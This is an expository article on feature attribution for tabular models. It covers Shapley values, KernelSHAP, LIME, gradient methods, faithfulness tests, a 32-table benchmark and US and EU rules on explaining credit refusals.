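# Faithfulness and Stability of Feature Attributions for Tabular Models, and Whether Unstable Training Makes Them Spurious

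## Tabular models and explanations of single predictions

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, against 10% for the average applicant. An attribution might assign 12 of the extra 20 percentage points to recent missed payments and 9 to high card balances, and subtract 1 for many years with the same employer. The set of contributions to one prediction is a *local attribution*. A *global attribution* gives each feature's importance over a whole dataset, often as the mean absolute value of its local attributions.

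These lists can mislead in two ways. An attribution can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match how the model's output depends on its inputs. A faithful attribution can also mislead if that dependence is an accident of training, so that an equally accurate model trained on the same data with a different random seed would have led to different reasons for the same applicant. How serious each problem is depends on the type of model and how the explanation method works.

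### The models

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as income, age or the number of open accounts. The columns have different units, and tables often mix numerical and categorical features. Many tables are small by machine learning standards. For example, *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) compared classifiers on tables of 522 to 96,320 rows and 5 to 77 columns.

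Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The sum is the log-odds of an event (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't), and each feature contributes its weight times its value. Fitting normally has one best solution, so the random seed makes almost no difference, though a change in the data can.

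A decision tree sends a row through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below 30,000, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the rows, with only a random subset of the columns available at each split.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it adds them one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the sum of the previous trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations. Randomness in training comes mainly from sampling rows or columns for each tree, if the user chooses to do so.

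A multilayer perceptron, the most basic kind of neural network, consists of layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each computed on a random batch of rows. Training with two different random seeds therefore generally produces two different functions.

Pretrained tabular models are the newest family. TabPFN is a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained once on synthetic tables. For a new task, it takes the labelled rows and the unlabelled row together as input and outputs a prediction without updating its weights. TabICL scales up the same approach, using synthetic data from structural causal models. Sena and Azevedo measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. TabPFN v2 averaged 0.872, compared with 0.851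 for a random forest and 0.714 for a single decision tree. They did not include boosted trees, and the random forest scored higher than TabPFN v2 on some tables, including the 1,000-row German credit data (0.851 against 0.810).

A trained model of any family is a function $f$ that maps a row $x$ to a number, usually a probability or a log-odds score. Readers of an attribution need to know which of the two it divides among the features, because contributions that add up on the log-odds scale do not add up on the probability scale.

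### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the version for models, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

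$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is thus the average change in output from adding it, over all possible orderings.

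Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of the properties that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out as axioms. The contributions add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Interchangeable features receive equal amounts, and a feature that never changes the output receives zero. The rule is also linear, so the attribution for an average of several models is the average of their attributions.

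The proof takes $v$ as given, but a tabular model needs a value in every column, so it is not obvious what it means for a feature to be absent. Explainers replace absent features with a fixed baseline or with values drawn from other rows. Those values can be drawn independently of the present features, which gives marginal Shapley values, or conditioned on them, which gives conditional Shapley values.

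A function of two features shows the arithmetic. Take $f = 2a + ab$, explain the point $a = b = 1$, and let an absent feature equal 0. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with $a$ alone, 0 with $b$ alone and 3 with both. If $a$ arrives first it adds 2 and $b$ then adds 1. If $b$ arrives first it adds nothing and $a$ then adds 3. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(2+3)=2.5,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(1+0)=0.5.$$

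The Shapley rule credits all of $2a$ to $a$ and splits $ab$ equally between the two features. The $ab$ term is an interaction that equals 1 at this point and contributes nothing unless both features are present.

Nobody could recover the interaction from the two numbers, because the function $g = 2.5a + 0.5b$, which has no interaction, yields the same attribution at the same point. Setting $b$ to 0 lowers $f$ from 3 to 2 but lowers $g$ only from 3 to 2.5, so someone who treats 0.5 as the effect of removing $b$ will be right about $g$ but will underestimate the effect on $f$ by half. When $a$ is 0, $b$ has no effect on $f$ at all.

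In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest on the age, sex and ticket class of the Titanic's passengers. It predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They fixed the features at the boy's values one at a time and recorded each change in the average prediction. When they fixed class before age, second class lowered the prediction by about 7 percentage points and age raised it by 81. When they fixed age before class, age raised it by 27 points and second class by 48. The Shapley value averages over such orders. SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular for explaining models, attributed 41 points to age and 24 to class. These figures don't show that the sign of the class effect depends on the order.

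The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the two-feature example is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, then $b$ receives 1 and $a$ receives 0, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey work through the same change of baseline for a product of two features and call both sets of attributions valid, since each compares the prediction with a different baseline. For a loan applicant, the baseline might be the average applicant or the average successful applicant, and the reasons can differ depending on which is used.

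### Computing them with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra column. Twenty columns already give more than a million. KernelSHAP avoids the full count by turning the problem into a regression:

1. Draw a sample of feature subsets.
2. For each subset, keep the applicant's values for the features in it, fill in the others from a set of background rows, and average the model's outputs.
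3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from 0/1 indicators of which features were present, giving a subset $S$ the weight $\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$.
4. Read off the coefficients as the attribution.

The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With four features, a subset of one or three gets weight 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly, which makes the contributions add up to the difference between them. If step 1 includes every subset, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With only a sample of subsets, they are estimates that vary slightly from sample to sample.

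KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so it works with any model family, but it is slow on some. Sena and Azevedo ran it on ShapPFN, their small pretrained model, explaining 50 rows from each of 14 tables against 150 background rows. It took 610 seconds on average, and 4,016 seconds on one table with only seven columns. ShapPFN can also output attributions along with its predictions. This took 0.06 seconds, and the attributions agreed closely with KernelSHAP's (a mean cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 is perfect).

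A tree has only as many distinct outputs as leaves, so TreeSHAP can track the total weight that all feature subsets send to each leaf without listing the subsets. The number of steps grows with $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees of $L$ leaves and depth $D$, which comes to about 400,000 elementary steps for 500 trees with 32 leaves and depth 5. The result is exact for the chosen way of filling in absent features, so rerunning TreeSHAP on the same model and row, with the same background data, gives the same numbers.

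### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one row with a simpler model that people can read. It samples artificial rows around that row and obtains the model's output for each. It then weights the samples by closeness to the original row and fits a linear model to the weighted samples, using the coefficients as the explanation.

According to Gosiewska and Biecek, LIME usually divides each numerical column of a table into quantile bins and works with yes-or-no features, such as whether a sampled row falls in the applicant's income bin. Someone has to choose the bins, the distribution of the artificial rows and the width of the neighbourhood, and no choice is obviously right when one column holds ages and another holds account types. The sampling also adds random variation.

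For the boy on the Titanic, LIME gave −0.16 for age, +0.41 for sex and −0.03 for class, while SHAP gave +0.41, −0.09 and +0.24. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions caused the disagreement. However, all three signs are reversed, which would also happen if the two packages were explaining opposite outcomes, so their comparison of two orders within a single method is safer evidence.

### Gradients and ablation

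For a model with smooth outputs, the simplest attribution is the input gradient, which is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the output with respect to each feature at the given row. The slope depends on the feature's units (the slope for income in dollars is a thousandth of the slope for income in thousands of dollars), so practitioners standardise the columns or multiply each slope by the feature's distance from a baseline. Gradient methods suit logistic regression and neural networks but not trees, whose output is piecewise constant and so has zero slope almost everywhere.

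Raw gradients can jump between neighbouring inputs, which Sarpong and Commey give as a main motive for SmoothGrad. This method adds random noise to the row many times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood the average covers. Integrated gradients averages along a path instead, the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the row $x$:

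$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Its contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do for the same baseline.

Feature ablation sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls, so it doesn't need gradients. It can miss features that substitute for each other. For example, if the output is the larger of $a$ and $b$ and both equal 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so ablation gives both features an attribution of zero.

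The function $f = 2a + ab$ at $a = b = 1$ shows how these methods differ. The LIME row assumes raw features and artificial samples spread symmetrically around the point. Slopes and contributions are on the same scale here because each feature is exactly 1 away from the baseline.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
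| Shapley value, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LIME | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablation to (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Every row is a correct calculation. The methods that give 3 and 1 count the interaction in full for both features, so they measure what changing one feature would do but do not divide a total into shares. Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. For $a^2b$ at the same point and baseline, integrated gradients gives two thirds to $a$ and one third to $b$, while the Shapley rule gives each a half.

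A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would change the model's decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 5,000 dollars more. Software usually finds such a change by searching for the nearest row, under a chosen distance measure, on the other side of the decision boundary.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The law requires explanations of single decisions most plainly in lending. In the United States, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) Regulation B, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The applicant is entitled to specific principal reasons, and failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient one. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to "accurately describe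 the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. It considers more than four reasons unlikely to help and prescribes no single method for choosing them. One method it accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. On a scorecard that adds up points, this gives the same ranking as marginal Shapley values with all applicants as the background. A boosted ensemble has no separate points for each factor, but SHAP values can serve as a substitute. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the accepted methods compare an applicant with an average, whereas a counterfactual compares her with the decision boundary, so the two can highlight different features. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists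 two circulars, withdrawn on 12 May 2025, on giving reasons for refusals based on complex algorithms, but the regulation and its interpretation remain.

European data protection law sets a similar requirement. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the firm responsible for such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that duty, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Where lenders assess creditworthiness automatically, its Article 18(8), in the copy on the legal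 site Lawplayer, entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The EU's AI Act also treats credit assessment as high-risk, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported.

### Where an explanation can go wrong or vary

The explainer can cause the reasons given to a refused applicant to be wrong or to change. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same model and row can disagree. This variation is *explainer noise*. Larger samples reduce it but don't correct errors caused by an unsuitable baseline or a linear fit that misses an interaction, which recur identically in every run.

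Small changes to the input can also change an explanation. If an applicant's income is just under a tree's threshold, a raise of ten dollars may move the applicant to another leaf, and the order of the reasons may change too. *Input robustness* is how little an explanation changes when the row changes slightly and the model stays fixed.

Lenders also retrain their models, with new data or just a new seed. *Retraining stability* is how little the explanation of the same row changes when they do. An exact and faithful explainer can't prevent such changes, because its attributions reflect whatever the new model does, even if the model responds to a feature in a way the data never supported.

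Someone has to choose a model family before explaining its predictions. On a table of speech sounds in Sena and Azevedo's comparison, a random forest scored 0.850 and TabPFN v2 scored 0.849, a gap too small to justify preferring either. Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, and its members can rely on different features.

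## What a faithful attribution reports and how faithfulness is tested

Claiming that two equally accurate models rely on different features requires a definition of reliance and a way to check that an explanation reports it correctly. Researchers have not agreed on either. They dispute whether a feature that a model does not use should receive credit for its predictions, and different tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

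### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, meaning convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They wrote about language models, but the same problem arises with tabular models. Suppose a credit model depends more on the hour at which an applicant filled in the form than on income. An attribution that ranks income first would be unfaithful, even though most people would find it more plausible than one that ranks the hour first. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

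Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether it matches the model would already understand the model. Correct answers cannot measure it either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to give the bad reasons behind it. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

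They also reject a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how closely explanations match a particular model, and for which inputs.

Much of the literature, in their account, assumes that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. For attributions of tabular models, this is close to a definition, because these attributions concern only how the output depends on the inputs. But the assumption doesn't specify which inputs the predictions must match on. Two models can agree on every row that occurs in practice and differ on rows that never will. Researchers who disagree about how to treat absent features in effect disagree about whether two such models should receive the same attributions.

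### Whether an unused feature can deserve credit

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Suppose also that conditional means are linear, so the expected value of $a$ is 0.95 when $b = 1$. The model is $f = a$, and the row to explain has $a = b = 1$. The model's output is 1 for this row and 0 on average, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

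Marginal Shapley values ignore the correlation, so knowing only $b$ leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing $a$ makes it 1, with or without $b$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

Conditional Shapley values take the correlation into account. Knowing only $b$ now raises the expected output to 0.95, and the result is

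$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.95)=0.525,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(0.95-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.475.$$

Almost half of the credit goes to $b$, although changing $b$ never changes the output. When the correlation is $\rho$, the unused feature receives $\rho/2$. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two ways of filling in features agree only if the features are independent, which is rare in real tables.

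Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values using a similar example, in which two binary features are always equal. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics, which may influence one another in unknown ways, from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers are the causes of the output, and anyone can change one without changing the others. Fixing some inputs in this way and letting the rest vary as they usually do gives exactly the marginal expectation. The original theory behind SHAP used conditional expectations, and the software replaced them with marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the theory wrong, so they advise against trying to "improve" the software by estimating conditional expectations more accurately.

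The opposite objection is that marginal values depend on the model's output for rows that never occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column independently creates rows where it is not the product, about which the model has learned little. The same happens with $a$ and $b$. When $a = 1$, real values of $b$ average about 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.31, but a marginal draw can easily pair $a = 1$ with $b = -1$, which is more than six standard deviations below that average.

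For $f = a$ this does no harm, because the output ignores $b$. But suppose the model also adds 10 to the output whenever $b$ is more than 1.5 below $a$. Only about one real row in a million meets this condition, so on real data the new model almost always gives the same output as the old one. With $a$ fixed at 1, however, 31% of marginal draws meet the condition, and the marginal Shapley values become 2.51 for $a$ and −1.51 for $b$. These values correctly describe the function as a whole, but an applicant would learn nothing useful from them about her own case.

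Conditional values stay the same for this altered model. However, Kumar and colleagues also point out that adding a redundant column to the data changes these values, even if the model's output doesn't depend on that column. The table below shows both problems for the row $a = b = 1$.

| Model | Marginal $a$ | Marginal $b$ | Conditional $a$ | Conditional $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
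| $f = a$, with an extra column that copies $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| $f = a$, plus 10 if $b < a - 1.5$ | 2.51 | −1.51 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The copy of $b$ also receives 0.317, so $b$ and its copy together receive more credit than the only feature the model uses. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. They also note that a developer can build a model so that such tools give misleading explanations of it.

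In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal Shapley value was 0, but its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with the other features. That nonzero value is a mistake if the goal is to describe what the model computes, but it can help an auditor check whether a model that excludes a protected characteristic still depends on it through other columns.

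To test marginal values on loans, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one after another, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. The result was predictable, since the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is

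$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the log-odds change when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment is better seen as an illustration of what marginal values mean than as independent evidence for them.

Conditional values do better in their second example. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment wants to learn about the disease, and a gene that the lasso dropped may be important to it.

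*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in absent features, based on how the real features cause one another. In the two-feature example, $b$ would receive 0.475 if it causes $a$, and 0 if $a$ causes $b$ or a third factor causes both. This method requires causal knowledge that the owner of a table often lacks.

Researchers still dispute whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes the conditional form as standard, leaves marginal values aside, and makes conditional values easier to compute. A conditional Shapley value needs an expected output for each subset of present features, and the best earlier approach trained a separate model for each subset. Olsen and Christensen instead used TabPFN, which was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons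 and only slightly worse than the best in the others. Conditional values still come from a second, estimated model of the data, whose errors add to those of the explainer.

Marginal values are better suited than conditional values to telling a refused applicant why a particular model refused her. A lender that named $b$ as a reason for a decision based on $a$ alone would break the US rules on reasons for refusal. The choice between the two also affects how stable explanations look after retraining. Suppose one training run produces $f = a$ and the next produces $f = b$, which is nearly as accurate. The marginal values of $a$ and $b$ change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, while the conditional values change only from 0.525 and 0.475 to 0.475 and 0.525. The conditional values look more stable here because they barely reflect the change in which feature the model uses.

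### Measuring faithfulness

Most tests change the input and compare the model's response with what the attribution predicts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the *infidelity* of an attribution $\phi$ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the row $x$. The term in square brackets is the resulting fall in the output, and $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better.

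The tester chooses the distribution of $I$, and the choice can determine which method has the lower infidelity. In the earlier example of $f = 2a + ab$ at $a = b = 1$, ablation gave 3 and 1, and the Shapley rule gave 2.5 and 0.5. Suppose the tester picks one of the two features at random and sets it to 0. The output falls by 3 or by 1, as ablation predicts, so ablation has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.25. If the tester instead sets both features to 0 at once, the output falls by 3. The Shapley values add up to 3 and have an infidelity of 0, while the ablation values add up to 4 and have an infidelity of 1.

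Yeh and colleagues prove that each of several common methods is optimal for some choice of the perturbation $I$. The input gradient is optimal when $I$ makes tiny changes to single features, ablation when $I$ sets single features to zero, and Shapley values when $I$ removes random subsets with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. A good score therefore shows that a method measures much the same thing as the test, which may not be what the reader of the explanation wants to know.

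Other tests use only the ranking of the features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the tester deletes the top-ranked features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester deletes all the other features, and a small fall is good. The two tests can conflict. Suppose $f = 0.6\max(a,b) + 0.4c$, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. An explanation that names only $a$ scores better on sufficiency than one that names only $c$, because keeping only $a$ leaves an output of 0.6 and keeping only $c$ leaves 0.4. But the explanation that names only $c$ scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting $c$ lowers the output by 0.4, whereas deleting $a$ changes nothing, since $b$ keeps the maximum at 1. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity,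 sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea by removing or restoring features one at a time, in order of importance, and tracking the output. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, combine them with a test called Sensitivity-$n$, which checks how well the sum of the attributions for a random subset of features predicts the change in output when that subset is removed. An explanation that ranks features correctly but gets the sizes of their attributions wrong can do well on the curves but will tend to do badly on Sensitivity-$n$.

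Another way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose workings are already known. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, compares attributions for a logistic regression with the model's coefficients. It also includes two deletion-style scores that measure how much the predicted probability changes when the tester perturbs the features an explanation ranks as important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU).

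Coefficients are slopes, not contributions, so they are not a neutral standard. An applicant with exactly average income has a marginal Shapley value of 0 for income, however large the income coefficient is. This comparison therefore penalizes exact Shapley values but not the input gradient on the log-odds scale, which equals the coefficients by definition.

Synthetic data can also build in an assumption about what "using" a feature means. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated labels from a rule that reads only $x_1$, but set the true importance of $x_2$ equal to its correlation with $x_1$. This standard gives an unused feature even more credit than conditional Shapley values do. A model trained on the labels can also differ from the rule that generated them. At a correlation of 0.9, their random forest had an accuracy of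 1.00, but $x_2$ received 39% of the forest's own feature importance because the forest split on it. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no credit would therefore have misdescribed the forest, even though it matched the rule.

Deletion tests have the same problem as marginal Shapley values, because deleting features may produce a row unlike any real one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) therefore argues for testing explanations only on realistic data, and counts an explanation as good if it picks out the features that best predict the model's output. But $b$ predicts the output of $f = a$ very well, so this test would score an explanation that lists $b$ second higher than one that lists an unrelated feature second, even though the model uses neither feature. Choosing a test therefore raises the same disagreement about how to treat absent features.

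Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, which the tester has to complete by choosing which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some choices over others. They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. One US bank has proposed selecting the reasons for refusal by comparing sets of a fixed size and taking the set with the highest average Shapley value. The legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open. Their conclusion seems right, and it means that a faithfulness score carries little information unless its author also states what the test changed and what it measured.

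### A benchmark on 32 tables

The largest recent comparison on tabular data, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), shows that faithfulness results depend heavily on the test. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification tables with 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each table. They then explained each model's predictions for up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong.

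They measured faithfulness in two ways. The *faithfulness estimate* perturbs features and measures how well the attributions correspond to the resulting changes in the prediction, from −1 to 1, where 1 is best. *Selectivity* replaces features with a baseline value in order of importance and tracks the prediction, from 0 to 1, where lower is better. They also measured the complexity of the explanations and how much the explanations changed when the input changed. The table gives the range of average scores across groups of models with similar predictive performance, with signs set so that a higher faithfulness estimate is better.

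| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Ablation scores far higher than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, reaching 0.98 to 1.00 in its best cases. But ablation replaces a feature and records the change in the prediction, which is almost the same procedure as the test. Pereira and colleagues say this similarity can inflate the result. The three methods score nearly the same on selectivity, which depends on the order of the features rather than the sizes of their attributions. The benchmark therefore gives no good reason to prefer ablation in general.

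The other two methods scored low partly because of their settings. KernelSHAP used 200 samples per explanation, too few to estimate each feature's contribution separately on the widest tables, which had more features than samples. LIME also used 200 samples, with a single fixed neighbourhood width, and the authors suspect this width explains much of its erratic behaviour.

More accurate models did not have more faithful explanations. Pereira and colleagues grouped models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Ablation showed no clear trend across the groups. For rows that all models classified correctly, KernelSHAP's average faithfulness estimate fell from 0.57 in the lowest group to 0.28 in the highest. The researchers suspect that complex tables, particularly those with many features, are harder to explain whatever the model's accuracy. Their evidence is modest. The number of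 features correlated most strongly (0.71) with the complexity score, whose maximum rises with the number of features by definition, and only weakly to moderately with faithfulness and robustness.

Explanations were somewhat less faithful for rows that all three models got wrong, mainly for LIME, whose average faithfulness was lower for these rows in eight of the ten groups. The differences for KernelSHAP were small and went in both directions, and ablation was less faithful in half of the groups and more faithful in the other half. Explainers do not use the correct label, so wrong predictions need not be harder to explain. Perhaps the models' outputs tend to change in complicated ways near rows that all three models get wrong, which a local linear fit would capture badly.

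### Misranked features

Even exact Shapley values can rank features in a way many readers would call wrong. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. They call a set of features a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

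A small function has both problems. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever $a = 1$. When $a = 0$, it is 4 if $b = 0$ and 0 if $b = 1$. In the row $a = b = 1$ the output is 1, and $a$ alone guarantees it, so $a$ is relevant and $b$ is not. The average output is 1.5. If $a$ arrives first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1. If $b$ arrives first, the expected output falls to 0.5, and $a$ then raises it to 1. The two effects of $a$ cancel:

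$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5.$$

Someone who read these numbers as importance would conclude that only $b$ mattered. Such cases also occur without numerical outputs like 4. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs have Shapley values that rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed".

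Later work narrowed this verdict. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function $v$, which specifies the output when only some features are present, and not to Shapley's rule for dividing the total. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics accept this diagnosis and propose different value functions. One such function is 1 if the present features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the function above, $a$ then receives 1 and $b$ receives 0. With the replacements that *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes, Shapley values are at least as hard to compute as with the usual value function.

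The original Shapley values are also defensible. They divide the difference between this output and the average, and $b = 1$ does lower the expected output when $a$ is unknown. They do not identify the features that guarantee the decision, so the examples are a sound objection to using them for that purpose. The examples do not show how often such misrankings occur in models trained on real tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how common these functions are to future research.

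### What cannot be inferred from an attribution

Applicants may care less about how each feature contributed to the current prediction than about what would happen if they changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common type of attribution cannot reliably answer this question. Suppose a model has one feature, with $x = 1$ in the applicant's row and $x = 0$ in the baseline. If contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline prediction, $x$ receives $f(1) - f(0)$. Two models with the same outputs at 0 and 1 therefore give the same attribution, even if one rises just beyond 1 and the other falls. The applicant can't tell from the attribution whether to raise $x$ or lower it.

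The theorem makes this general. Fix a row, a feature, a neighbourhood around the feature's value and two possible behaviours of the model in that neighbourhood, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the attribution has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

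$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

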